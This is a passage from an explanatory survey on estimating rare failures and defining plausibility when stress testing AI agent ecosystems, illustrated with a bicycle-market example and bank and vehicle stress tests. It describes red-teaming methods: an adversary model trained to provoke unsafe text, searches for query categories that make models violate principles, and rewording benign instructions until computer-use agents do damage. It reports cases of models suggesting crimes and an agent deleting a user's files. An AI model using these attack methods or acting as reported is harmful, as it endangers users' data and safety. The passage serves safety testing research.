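where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the noise and $I$ measures how improbable the most likely failure path is. $C$ is a correction for the other failure paths near it. *Scalable Methods for Computing Sharp Extreme Event Probabilities in Infinite-Dimensional Stochastic Systems* (2023) describes the estimate in these terms, as the probability of the most likely event times a factor for its neighbourhood. For normally distributed uncertainty the first-order version agrees with the engineers' method, with $I = \beta^2/2$, according to *Computing Rare Probabilities of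 Voltage Collapse* (2026).

Suppose mode A has $I = 1$ and $C = 1$. Mode B's best path is less likely ($I = 1.5$), but it has many more paths around it ($C = 1{,}000$). At a noise strength of 0.1, mode B is about seven times as probable as mode A. At 0.05, mode A is about 22 times as probable as mode B. As the noise gets weaker, the exponential term eventually outweighs any fixed number of extra paths. *A basic introduction to large deviations* (2011) explains that the most probable path determines the probability in this limit. *Instantons for rare events in heavy-tailed distributions* (2020) adds that a system which reaches the rare outcome will then almost surely have followed a path close to the most probable one.

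These results require assumptions beyond weak noise. *Scalability of the second-order reliability method for stochastic differential equations* (2025) assumes a single most likely path and a condition on the curvature of the problem around it. *Extreme event quantification in dynamical systems with random components* (2018) assumes that every other part of the failure region remains much less likely than the most likely point. Without that assumption, one has to rule out that less likely regions "accumulate and eventually dominate the probability". In the bicycle market, Mode B dominates in this way.

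Such accumulation is more likely when there are many variables. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) points out that in high dimensions most of the failure probability comes from regions of low density and large volume, so the area around the design point may contribute little. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lunar lander with 400 normally distributed sensor errors per run. The most likely run has no errors, and its density is about $10^{87}$ times that of a typical run, yet no real run would look like it. Similarly, the most likely failure is unrealistic because it contains only the errors needed to make the lander miss its pad.

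Agent ecosystems rarely meet these conditions. Language models have a temperature setting that resembles the strength of noise, and at very low temperatures a model nearly always picks its most probable next token. But testers have no such setting for users, who can express one request in many ways. The most likely path is more informative when a failure depends on one or two distinct events. For example, a faulty update that occurs on one day in 1,000 is a single event, so its probability is not spread over thousands of wordings.

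### The likelihood of an exact prompt

The difference between a path and a mode is especially large in text. In *ASTPrompter*, Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied adaptive stress testing to language models and, unlike Chakraborty and colleagues, kept a likelihood term in the reward. They trained one model, the adversary, to continue Reddit conversations in ways that lead a second model, the defender, to write unsafe text. The defender was a base model, which predicts text but has had no further training as an assistant. They used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the results.

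For a conversation so far $s$, the adversary's addition $a$ and the defender's continuation $s'$, the reward is

$$R = \alpha\,U(s') + \zeta\,U(a,s') + \gamma\,\frac{\log p_{\text{defender}}(a \mid s)}{\text{length}(a)}.$$

$U$ is the classifier's probability that a text is unsafe. The first term applies it to the defender's words alone, and the second applies it to both models' words together. The last term is the average log-probability per token of the adversary's words. The negative of this average is the logarithm of perplexity, a common measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 39 means that, on average, each token was as hard to predict as a choice among 39 equally likely options. The weights $\alpha$, $\zeta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance between the three terms.

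Hardy and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B over conversations of three turns:

| Source of the adversary's text | Unsafe continuations by the defender | Log perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter | 39.0% | 3.67 |
| Model fine-tuned on prompts known to elicit toxic text | 7.4% | 3.53 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attack | 5.7% | 4.42 |
| Prompts that people wrote to provoke unsafe replies | 3.0% | 4.28 |
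| Untrained copy of the defender | 2.6% | 3.07 |

ASTPrompter was about five times as successful as the best alternative, and its text was only slightly less predictable than the fine-tuned model's. Hardy and colleagues found a trade-off when they varied $\gamma$, because training for unsafe replies alone made the prompts less predictable. Within each method, however, more predictable prompts tended to succeed more often.

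Dividing a prompt's log-probability by its length removes the preference for short prompts, but the resulting score no longer ranks prompts by probability. A prompt of 10 tokens and one of 100 tokens can both have an average log-probability of −3 and so receive the same likelihood reward, even though the shorter one is about $10^{117}$ times as probable. Hardy and colleagues' method also balances likelihood against success, whereas the original formulation can put success first.

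This reward uses the probability that the defender assigns to a prompt, which can differ from how often people write it. The prompts written by people had a higher perplexity than text from the untrained copy of the defender. The score also depends on the choice of defender. Text from an adversary based on Qwen-7B had a log perplexity of 1.17 when Qwen-7B was the defender and 2.50 when Llama 3.1 8B was.

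Even a perfect model of users would give any exact prompt of moderate length a tiny probability. At ASTPrompter's average log perplexity, a 20-token prompt has a probability of about $10^{-32}$, so a service that received a billion prompts a day would practically never receive it. If the failure occurs in use, it will be because other prompts cause it too. The probability of the one prompt doesn't indicate how many others there are. Some failures depend on an exact wording, while others survive almost any paraphrase. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings can change the probability of harm by orders of magnitude, which suggests that the tester has to check how much a failure depends on its wording.

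### Searching for categories of queries

One way to deal with this is to search for descriptions that each cover many prompts. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) call these descriptions categories, for example "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." They look for categories in which a model often violates a principle, such as not being sexist or not encouraging illegal behaviour. They took the 12 principles from the published constitution for Anthropic's Claude models and tested seven models from five companies.

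The method needs a source of realistic queries. Rahn and colleagues collected 1.4 million queries from public datasets, using only the first message of each conversation. A language model described each query with ten attributes, such as its topic, tone or format. They used these descriptions to train a category generator, which writes categories like those in the data, and a query generator, which writes queries that fit a given category. To score a category, they generate 16 queries, send them to the model under test and average the scores that a separate reward model gives to the answers, where a higher score means a worse violation.

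They developed two search algorithms:

- **Category-Level RL** uses reinforcement learning to train the category generator to write higher-scoring categories. The query generator stays fixed, so the search cannot raise the score by producing strange, finely tuned prompts.
- **Query-Category Iteration** keeps a small pool of the worst-scoring exchanges found so far. A language model describes what their queries have in common, and that description becomes the next category. The algorithm then tries queries from the category, from versions with some attributes removed and from random categories, and updates the pool.

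Rahn and colleagues compared both algorithms with random sampling of categories, which they liken to simulating a deployment. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the model under test. The comparison covered all 12 principles on Llama 3.1 8B and three of them on three other models. In every setting, both algorithms found much higher-scoring categories than random sampling did. For the principle that an assistant should not advocate AI supremacy, the best category for Llama scored 11.7 with Category-Level RL, 10.9 with Query-Category Iteration and 2.9 with random sampling. Query-Category Iteration usually needed fewer queries, although its final scores were often slightly lower.

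Many of the categories contained innocent requests. When users asked for ten business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes such as staging accidents for insurance money. GPT-4.1 Mini recommended makeshift blades and lockpicks to users who asked for a list of prison survival tools. Rahn and colleagues had to add a filter to find such cases, because without it the search often led to queries that openly asked for bad behaviour.

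The rate at which a category causes violations in use is

$$P(\text{query falls in } c) \times P(\text{violation} \mid c).$$

Rahn and colleagues recognise that a category can cause many violations either because it fails often or because many users send such queries. But their search maximises the average severity of violations within a category and ignores the category's share of traffic, which rewards narrow categories. Category-Level RL found some categories with ten or more attributes, and one required Spanish profanity and a particular closing word. When Rahn and colleagues randomly removed attributes from a category, the average score fell. Query-Category Iteration limits the number of attributes, so its categories are usually broader.

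One of their examples shows the effect of leaving out how often each category of query occurs. Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29 per cent of its answers to one category of query, which asked in Russian for a set number of drawbacks of Paris for tourists. If one query in ten million fits this category, a service with a billion queries a day would give about 29 such answers daily. A broader category that makes up one query in 10,000 and fails once in 1,000 times would cause 100 failures a day, but the search would rank it far lower.

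A tester could bring the method closer to adaptive stress testing by estimating each category's share from a sample of logs and adding the logarithm of that share to the logarithm of the violation rate. If a category in the bicycle market were "the seller's agent adds a fee after the price is agreed", the tester would estimate how often sellers' agents do this and how often the buyer's agent then overspends. Rahn and colleagues' data would not be enough, because a category of negotiations has to describe several messages from more than one agent.

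### How the search method affects the result

Another approach is to sample failures in proportion to their probability. The target is the failure distribution, which is the disturbance model restricted to the disturbances that cause failure and rescaled to sum to one:

$$p^{*}(x) = \begin{cases} p(x)/P_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } x \text{ causes failure} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example with the forged notice and the late fee, about 100 of every 101 samples from this distribution would involve the fee. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) argues for approximating the whole distribution because searches for a failure tend to converge on a single path.

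Sampling from the failure distribution is difficult when failures are rare. Delecki and colleagues use a diffusion model, a type of neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples like its training data. They first train it on disturbances drawn from $p(x)$. In each later round, they generate new disturbances with the model, simulate them, and retrain the model on those that came closest to failure. The threshold for keeping a disturbance tightens each round until only those that cause failure qualify. The result only approximates the failure distribution, because they use $p(x)$ directly only for the first batch.

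To test the approximation, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 failures by random sampling for each of five test problems. For the lunar lander this took two billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core. They measured coverage, the share of these true failures that had a generated failure close by. On the lander, adaptive stress testing caused failure in 91 per cent of runs but covered only 3 per cent of the true failures, while the diffusion method caused failure in 67 per cent of runs and covered 88 per cent. On an autopilot that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground, coverage was 0.2 per cent for adaptive stress testing and 98 per cent for the diffusion method. Low coverage is expected from a method that looks for a single failure, but it means that a high failure rate in such a search is little evidence of how varied the failures are.

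A sampling method can also misrepresent which failures are common. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) compares a diffusion model with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a normal distribution to the failures found so far. The test case was a simulated car meeting another vehicle at a crossroads. When the other vehicle came from the east, the cross-entropy method produced many failures of kinds that were rare in the true distribution. The method missed common kinds when the vehicle came from the west, and found no failures when it came from the south. Random sampling needed 707 million runs to find 1,028 collisions in the southern case, while 21 per cent of the diffusion model's samples caused one.

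*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptive stress testing and the diffusion method on the driving software of a commercial automated truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. All the methods used the same disturbance model, a normal distribution centred on zero whose spread grows with distance. Warner and colleagues chose it as a limit the sensors must meet and did not fit it to measured errors.

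| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Mean log-probability | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion method | 300 | 3.1% | −1491 | $0.518 |

The collision rates for the two search methods measure how well they find failures, not how often the truck would crash under this noise. There were no collisions in 2,000 random runs, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the probability of a crash is about 0.15 per cent.

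Adaptive stress testing found collisions with far less computation than the diffusion method, but its collisions were much less likely. Taken at face value, the gap of about 1,380 between the mean log-probabilities corresponds to a factor of $10^{599}$. Part of the gap could come from run length, because Warner and colleagues add up the log-probabilities only until the collision. In their units the density is never above 0.80, so each further step lowers the total by at least 0.23. They also report that the diffusion method's collisions were about as likely as ordinary random runs. But the totals for random runs cover the whole simulation, so equal totals would mean the collisions were less likely per step.

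This result also weakens the ceiling that Koren and colleagues describe. The ceiling holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and they acknowledge that the method can get stuck at a local one. Warner and colleagues found that the diffusion method consistently produced more likely collisions than adaptive stress testing, so the likelihood of a typical collision from adaptive stress testing was not a ceiling. Adaptive stress testing also introduced errors that the collision did not need. The truck had to perceive the other vehicle too far to the left for a collision to happen, but the search first pushed the perceived position to the right. Such unnecessary errors make a path less likely under a distribution centred on zero.

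The search settings also affected the mean log-probability. Before the main experiment, Warner and colleagues trained adaptive stress testing with various settings for 300 runs each. The mean log-probability ranged from −1186 to −7513, although the truck software and disturbance model stayed the same. Raising the penalty for a run without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 72 to 96 per cent and lowered the mean log-probability from −2124 to −5360. With a larger penalty, the search can score higher by choosing very unlikely errors that lead to a collision than by choosing more likely errors that don't.

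The diffusion method's results are harder to judge here than in the earlier tests because random sampling found no collisions in tests of the commercial software, so Warner and colleagues had no true failures to measure coverage against. The method's 300 test runs produced nine collisions. In four, the truck could not have braked in time, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the driving software.

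## Rival definitions of plausibility

Warner and colleagues chose a disturbance model in advance, so they could give every search method the same one. Someone testing an agent ecosystem first has to decide what makes a disturbance plausible. Statisticians, bank supervisors, lawmakers and AI researchers use at least seven definitions of plausibility, which require different evidence and can rank the same disturbances in opposite orders.

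Three cases from the bicycle market show how these definitions differ. In each case, the user is willing to pay at most $200, but her agent pays more.

- A clumsy request. The user types "bike max 200 or 250 w helmet no just bike asap thx", and the agent takes 250 as the limit. About one request in ten is this untidy.
- An instalment update. The company behind the agent's model releases an update that lets agents pay in instalments, which no earlier update has done. The agent compares only the first instalment with the limit.
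- A motiveless message. A seller's agent still has its own bicycle to sell, but it politely recommends a rival's bicycle for $230. The rival pays no commission. The buyer's agent takes the advice.

### Probability in real use

Adaptive stress testing treats a disturbance as more plausible the more probable it is in real use. The tester needs records of use, or a model fitted to them, and has to count texts by category. The clumsy request, as a category, has a probability of 0.1 and lowers the reward by 2.3. If the market's logs hold 30,000 messages from sellers' agents and none recommends a rival for no reason, the probability of the motiveless message is at most about 1 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence, and it lowers the reward by at least 9.2. The instalment update has never happened, so it has no frequency.

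Measured probabilities can also be expensive to obtain and can soon go out of date. Warner and colleagues note that the noise of real vehicle sensors is skewed, expensive to measure and specific to one hardware configuration. The replies of a seller's agent are just as specific to its model and instructions, which its owner can change in an afternoon.

A defender of this definition can answer that a probability doesn't have to be a frequency. Someone who follows the industry may estimate a 5 per cent chance that an instalment update is in force on a given day next year, and others can check many such forecasts against events. That estimate adds −3.0 to the reward. But another forecaster may say 0.1 per cent, which adds −6.9, and the search treats either number exactly as it would a frequency from 21 million flight hours.

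### Distance from normal behaviour

Bank stress tests estimate how much a bank would lose in a bad economic scenario. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2008), in *Macro Stress and Worst Case Analysis of Loan Portfolios*, search for the most harmful scenario within a set distance of what the bank expects. They use the Mahalanobis distance,

$$\text{Maha}(r) = \sqrt{(r-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\mu)} .$$

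Here $r$ lists the values of the risk factors, such as interest rates and exchange rates, and $\mu$ lists their expected values. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how widely each factor varies and how the factors move together. With a single factor, the distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. To use the formula in the bicycle market, a tester would first have to describe requests and messages with numbers, such as their length or the price they mention.

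The formula matches rarity only if the data form one cloud that thins out evenly from its centre. Breuer and colleagues assume an elliptical distribution, such as the normal distribution, but users' requests may not follow one. Suppose a tester gives tidy requests the value 0 and clumsy ones the value 1. If one request in ten is clumsy, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so every clumsy request lies three standard deviations from the mean, where a normal distribution would put only 0.27 per cent of cases at that distance or beyond. The motiveless message, by contrast, lies close to the centre because its length, tone and price are ordinary. A tester can correct the error for clumsy requests by fitting a separate centre to each style of request, but this requires knowing the styles and how common they are, which already amounts to most of a probability model.

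The instalment update has no finite distance, because a feature that has been 0 in every record has zero variance, and the formula would divide by that variance.

#### Irrelevant factors

Earlier bank stress tests defined plausible scenarios by probability. They searched for the greatest loss within the smallest ellipsoid around the expected values that contained, say, 95 per cent of the probability. Breuer and colleagues point out that the greatest loss found this way depends on how many risk factors the bank has listed, including factors that have no effect on its loans.

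For independent normal factors, the region that holds 95 per cent of the probability extends 1.96 standard deviations from the mean with one factor, 2.45 with two, 4.28 with ten and 11.15 with a hundred. If a portfolio depends on a single exchange rate, adding nine irrelevant factors therefore lets the search move that rate by 4.28 standard deviations instead of 1.96. The reported worst loss rises although neither the portfolio nor the economy has changed. Breuer, in *Overcoming dimensional dependence of worst case scenarios and maximum loss*, calls the effect counter-intuitive and notes that it also appears when the added factors are highly correlated with existing ones.

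The same thing would happen in the bicycle market. If a tester recorded nine harmless features of each message, such as the hour it arrived, and kept the 95 per cent rule, the search could try much larger delivery charges.

Breuer and colleagues keep irrelevant factors from changing the scenarios by fixing the radius, which is how far the search may go from the expected values. If the radius is three standard deviations, the search can move the exchange rate by up to three standard deviations, however many irrelevant factors the bank lists. In *Extremely (un)likely*, Mouy, Archer and Selmi also offer a method whose scenarios stay the same when someone adds factors unrelated to the rest.

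A fixed radius also has a drawback, which is that the degree of rarity it represents changes with the number of factors. A radius of 3 contains 99.7 per cent of outcomes for one normal factor but only 47 per cent for ten, so with ten factors most ordinary days fall outside the "plausible" region. But Breuer and colleagues regard the number of factors as partly arbitrary, which is a good reason to leave it out of the definition. They also show that when a scenario specifies only some factors, the most plausible way to fill in the others is to give each its expected value given the specified ones, which adds nothing to the distance.

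Suppose asking prices and delivery charges have a correlation of 0.8, and a tester raises the asking price by two standard deviations. If the delivery charge stays at its overall average, the distance is 3.3. If the charge rises by 1.6 standard deviations, as the correlation predicts, the distance is 2.0. So a tester who changes one variable and holds the others at their averages can make a scenario less plausible than it needs to be.

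#### Distance between distributions

Relative entropy measures the distance between two whole distributions. It suits claims such as "users will write more carelessly next year", which concern a change in frequencies and no particular request. For a discrete variable, the relative entropy of an alternative distribution $P$ from a reference distribution $P_0$ is

$$I(P \,\|\, P_0) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{P_0(x)} .$$

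The relative entropy between a distribution and the reference is zero if the two are identical. If the share of clumsy requests rises from 10 per cent in the reference to 30 per cent, it is 0.15. *Systematic stress tests with entropic plausibility constraints* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) searches for the worst distribution whose relative entropy to the reference does not exceed a fixed limit.

Relative entropy is infinite if $P$ gives any probability to something that has none under $P_0$. A $P_0$ built from past updates gives the instalment update no probability, so it rules out any alternative that gives the update even one chance in a billion. But if the tester gives the update one chance in a million under $P_0$, an alternative that raises this to one in a hundred has a relative entropy of only 0.08, less than that of the change in clumsy requests. Whether the update counts as plausible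 therefore depends almost entirely on whether somebody thought to include it in $P_0$.

Breuer and Csiszár (2013) themselves raise a version of this objection in *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*. Any event that is impossible under the reference distribution is also impossible under every distribution within a finite relative entropy of it, and they ask whether anyone who uses a continuous distribution can be sure that the real one is not discrete. They reply that one can add distributions close to those already in the set, with similar expected losses, and hardly change the result. This works for a fine-grained discrete version of a continuous price, but not for the instalment update, which creates a new way to overspend and so can change the expected loss a great deal. They also say that the maximum distance has to be "chosen by hand".

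### Consistency with observations

History matching is a statistical method for finding which simulator settings could have produced the observed data. It discards settings that fit badly and keeps the rest without picking a best one. Iskauskas, Knobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Calibration of Non-Perturbative Models with History Matching*, apply it to simulators of particle collisions with about 20 adjustable parameters. Trying every combination of just the highest and lowest values would take more than half a million runs, so they use an emulator, which is a fast statistical approximation of the simulator with an estimate of its error.

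O'Gara, Kerr and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching*, use the method on an epidemic model in which simulated people infect one another. For a setting $\theta$, the implausibility measure is

$$I(\theta) = \frac{|\,z - \hat{f}(\theta)\,|}{\sqrt{V_{\text{emulator}} + V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{observation}}}} ,$$

where $z$ is the observed value and $\hat{f}(\theta)$ is the emulator's prediction. The three variances cover the emulator's error, the simulator's departure from reality and errors in the observations. A common rule discards settings that score above 3, because at least 95 per cent of any continuous distribution with a single peak lies within three standard deviations of its mean. If there are several outputs, O'Gara and colleagues use the largest score. *The Parameter Space of Galaxy Formation* (2010) also describes a single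 score that combines the outputs and takes account of how they are related, but choosing a cutoff for it is more complicated.

A marketplace tester would apply the measure to the settings that generate disturbances, such as the share of sellers' agents that add a late fee. Suppose 4 per cent of real deals end above the buyer's limit, and a simulation with a certain share of late fees gives 6 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points for the emulator and 0.4 for the observations, and the tester assumes that the simulator is otherwise perfect, the score is 4 and the tester rejects the setting. If the tester also allows for simulator error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the score falls to 2.8 and the tester keeps the setting.

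As this example suggests, a setting can score well because it fits or because the tester is very unsure, and a tester who allows for enough uncertainty will rule out no settings at all. Iskauskas and colleagues point out that a good score can have either cause, so they call the surviving settings "non-implausible" or "not yet ruled out".

The method's advantage is that it can reject every setting. According to Iskauskas and colleagues, methods that compute a probability distribution over settings always return one, even if no setting matches the observations. O'Gara and colleagues note that if no setting survives, both the model and the allowance for its errors need to be re-examined. In their study, four rounds reduced 2.56 million combinations of four parameters to 21,114, or 0.82 per cent. This took 5,300 simulator runs, while an earlier calibration of the same model had used more than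 100,000. But they assumed no model error or observation error, and they lowered the cutoff from 3 to 2.5 partway through. Each choice shrinks the surviving region, so the 0.82 per cent partly reflects how strict they were.

In the bicycle market, a simulation in which one request in ten is clumsy would match the logs. A simulation in which 1 per cent of sellers' messages were motiveless would predict 300 such messages among the 30,000 recorded, and it would score about 17 if the only error were random variation in the count. A rate of one in a million would pass easily. The instalment update also passes, because logs from before the update look the same whether or not it is coming. History matching can exclude frequent disturbances that left no trace, but it does little to constrain rare or new ones.

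### Order without numbers

Experts who refuse to assign a probability to an event may still agree that it would surprise them more than another event would. Several theories turn such judgements into a formal measure.

A possibility measure, which the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1978, gives every event a value from 0 (impossible) to 1 (entirely possible). The value for "A or B" is the larger of the two:

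$$\Pi(A \cup B) = \max\{\Pi(A), \Pi(B)\} .$$

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions count degrees of surprise. An event with rank 0 is unsurprising, higher ranks mean greater surprise, and an impossible event has an infinite rank. The rules are

$$\kappa(A \cup B) = \min\{\kappa(A), \kappa(B)\}, \qquad \kappa(A \cap B) = \kappa(A) + \kappa(B \mid A) .$$

The second rule lets a tester add up surprise along a path, much as adaptive stress testing adds up log-probabilities. If $-\kappa$ replaced $\log p$ in the reward, the search would return the least surprising failure.

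Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern's plausibility measures are more general than either. The values need not be numbers, and two events may have no order between them. Apart from fixing the lowest and highest values, the only requirement is that an event is at least as plausible as any event it contains:

$$A \subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Pl}(A) \le \text{Pl}(B) .$$

Probability and possibility measures both satisfy this, and so do ranking functions once the order of the ranks is reversed.

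An order ranks failures by plausibility, but it doesn't give amounts that a tester can add up. Suppose a tester knows only that failure $a$ is more plausible than $b$, and $b$ more plausible than $c$. Probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 fit this order, and so do 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. With the first set, $a$ is four times as probable as $b$ and $c$ together, but with the second it is less probable than the two together.

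Ranking functions can compare groups, but the result can be misleading. If each rank stands for a factor of ten, the forged payment notice, with its probability of $10^{-4}$, has rank 4, and each of the 10,000 wordings of the late fee has rank 6. The rule for "or" also gives the late fee as a whole rank 6, although its total probability of $10^{-2}$ corresponds to rank 2. The tester would repeat the error of comparing single paths and conclude that the forged notice is the less surprising failure.

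Supporters can reply that experts should rank kinds of events rather than individual sentences. Someone who knows the market would give "a seller adds a fee after agreeing a price" rank 2 without thinking about wordings, but would have no rank for any one sentence. This works as long as the experts know which kinds to consider. For the three cases, most experts would probably find the clumsy request unsurprising and the motiveless message much more surprising. They might decline to compare either with the instalment update. Friedman and Halpern's measures allow this, but a search for a single best failure does not.

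### Judged realism

People or language models can also read an input and judge whether a user could have written it. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses such judgements to look for innocent instructions that lead computer-use agents to do damage. These agents operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard.

The method begins with ordinary tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents. A language model reads the task, proposes a plausible harm and slightly rewords the instruction to make that harm more likely. Three other models score the new instruction from 0 to 100 on six criteria, and at least two must accept it.

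| Criterion | What the judges assess | Minimum score for a starting instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Benignity | Whether the instruction still has a natural, safe reading | 70 |
| Realism | Whether a typical user would phrase it this way | 75 |
| Contextual plausibility | Whether the files and programs exist and the task is possible | 80 |
| Goal preservation | Whether the main aim of the original task is unchanged | 70 |
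| Harm plausibility | Whether the ambiguity could believably lead to a clear harm | 50 |
| Implicitness | Whether the instruction avoids naming the harm | 70 |

An agent then carries out the instruction. If the agent does no harm, a language model reads the record of the run and rewrites the instruction, up to ten times. The minimum realism score rises to 85 at this stage.

In one case, the user asked the agent to clean up "any untracked files and build artifacts" and then upload the project. Nobody had yet saved a version of it, so every file counted as untracked. The agent noticed this, deleted all the files and uploaded an empty update.

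Jones and colleagues prepared 361 starting instructions from 66 tasks, at a cost of about $225. On tasks with basic system programs, an automated evaluator found harm for up to 72.5 per cent of the starting instructions given to Claude 4.5 Haiku, 81.6 per cent for OpenAI's Operator and 85.0 per cent for Claude 4.5 Opus. On tasks that involve several applications, the figures were 60.8, 67.8 and 86.7 per cent. The team tested Opus on a random sample of 60 instructions of each type. For Haiku and Operator, they counted only tasks in which the original wording had caused no harm in five runs. Three researchers checked a selection of the reported harms and confirmed 79.5 per cent of them by majority vote.

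These percentages show how often a search with several attempts succeeds. They are not rates of harm in use, because a realism score measures whether a user could write an instruction, not how many users do. Between 69 and 86 per cent of the successes also required rewriting after the first attempt. An optimiser that keeps rewriting until the judges' scores are high enough may find instructions that are less like what users write than those language-model scores suggest. The three judges agreed only moderately over 1,271 evaluations, so the score depends partly on which judge gives it. Even a high score on all six criteria is only partly a judgement about users, because harm plausibility rises with the severity of the harm and implicitness concerns how good a test the instruction makes.

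Judged realism has the advantages that it works where no logs exist and deals directly with text. Jones and colleagues also give evidence that the checks matter. When they removed the quality check during rewriting, the instructions were of lower quality and, perhaps surprisingly, caused harm less often. The 117 instructions that people had verified on the two Claude models also caused harm on seven other agents, in 35 to 54 per cent of cases over three attempts each. The failures therefore don't all depend on the quirks of one model, although this result doesn't show how common the instructions are.

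The judges' scale would probably exclude the clumsy request. An instruction that is plausible but awkward gets about 50 points for realism, well below the minimum of 75, even though one user in ten writes this way. The motiveless message would score well because it is polite, fluent and about bicycles. A judge could object to it only by considering the sender's interests, which none of the six criteria covers. Users don't write the instalment update, so a tester would need different criteria for it.

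### Legal and supervisory norms

Laws and standards often require developers to prepare for events that a careful person would expect. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This covers use outside the intended purpose that could result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. The inclusion of other AI makes the definition well suited to agent ecosystems, although a shopping agent would probably not count as high-risk. But the Act defines foreseeable misuse in terms of foreseeable behaviour, without defining "foreseeable".

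For cars that keep to their lane automatically, United Nations Regulation No. 157 forbids collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Because the collision must be preventable, the car's maker isn't responsible when another driver swerves too late for a competent and careful driver to avoid it, even if the swerve was foreseeable.

Banking supervisors ask for scenarios that are "severe but plausible", and economists have tried to quantify plausibility. *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017) defines a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible probability of happening, judged with a forecasting model. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) turns the Basel Committee's requirements for stress tests into precise definitions, and defines plausibility as a region of the distribution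 of risk factors.

Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios*, evaluate the scenarios that EU authorities use for banks. They start from a statistical model of the economy and measure how far its random shocks must depart from their baseline distribution to produce the scenario. They convert this measure, which is closely related to relative entropy, to the equivalent bias of a coin, from 0.5 for a fair coin to 1 for a coin that always lands the same way. The 2020 scenario scored 0.81, the 2023 one about 0.93 and the 2025 one about 0.90. Figueres and colleagues consider 0.8 a sensible lower bound for a scenario that is severe but plausible. This bound excludes scenarios that are too mild, but limiting implausibility would require an upper bound.

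They also compare the path of economic output in each scenario with the worst 5, 10 and 20 per cent of outcomes that a second model predicts under the same financial stress. On this measure the 2025 scenario is more severe than the 2023 one, the reverse of the first result, although both methods are reasonable interpretations of the same phrase.

A critic can therefore say that a norm doesn't define plausibility unless one of the other definitions supplies its content. Lawyers might answer that this openness is useful, because a norm places a duty on someone, who cannot escape it by pointing out that an event has no recorded frequency. Nobody has logs of the instalment update, for example, but companies regularly add payment features to shopping services, so a regulator could reasonably expect the agent's developer to have considered it. The clumsy request is plainly foreseeable. The motiveless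 message is harder to classify, since a careful developer would expect bad advice from sellers' agents but would expect it to benefit the seller.

### Specification limits

A tester can also count a disturbance as plausible if the specification requires the system to withstand it. The noise model in the truck study sets a limit of this kind. It gives errors along the road a standard deviation of 1 plus 0.02 times the distance to the other vehicle. Warner and colleagues reason that a sensor that meets the limit makes errors no larger than those in the model, so the truck should be at least as safe in use as in the simulation.

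Narrower noise can't cause more failures if the noise is normal and centred on zero, and the set of harmless errors is convex and symmetric about zero. A theorem that the statistician Theodore Anderson published in 1955 implies this. Convex means that the straight line between any two harmless errors contains only harmless errors. In practice, these conditions on harmless errors would mean that errors up to some size are safe in every direction and larger ones are not.

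Safety checks can break the condition, because they often react to large errors and miss moderate ones. Suppose the buyer's agent has agreed to pay $180 and the final bill differs from this by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero. The agent asks its user about any increase above $30, so it overspends only if the increase is between $20 and $30. This happens in 3.9 per cent of purchases if the standard deviation is $100, and in 9.2 per cent if it is $20. A market that easily met a $100 limit on the standard deviation would therefore be more dangerous than one that barely met it. A similar effect is possible in the truck's software, which also has safety overrides.

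A second difficulty is that the noise model treats the errors at different steps as independent. The truck's collisions required errors to the left, and 50 of those in a row have a probability of about $10^{-15}$ under the model. But a badly calibrated sensor could produce such a series on every trip, with each error well inside the limit. The simulation could check whether a small, steady error would be enough for a collision, which can't be determined from a limit on the spread alone.

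In response, the specification can limit the average error and the correlation between steps as well as the spread. The tester can also repeat the search with narrower noise to see whether failures become rarer. The result then applies to any component that meets the limits, which is an advantage when parts change often. In the bicycle market, the specification might include rules on message format, maximum delays and notice of updates. It would allow the clumsy request if the agent's developer promises to handle everyday language. It would also allow the motiveless message, because rules about format don't concern motives. It would exclude the instalment update unless the provider's contract covers new payment features.

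### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | Clumsy request | Instalment update | Motiveless message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in real use | High | No frequency, only forecasts | Very low |
| Distance from normal behaviour | Far from the average | Infinitely far, if unlisted | Close to the average |
| Consistency with observations | Not ruled out | Not ruled out | Ruled out only if frequent |
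| Order without numbers | Unsurprising | Perhaps not comparable | Surprising |
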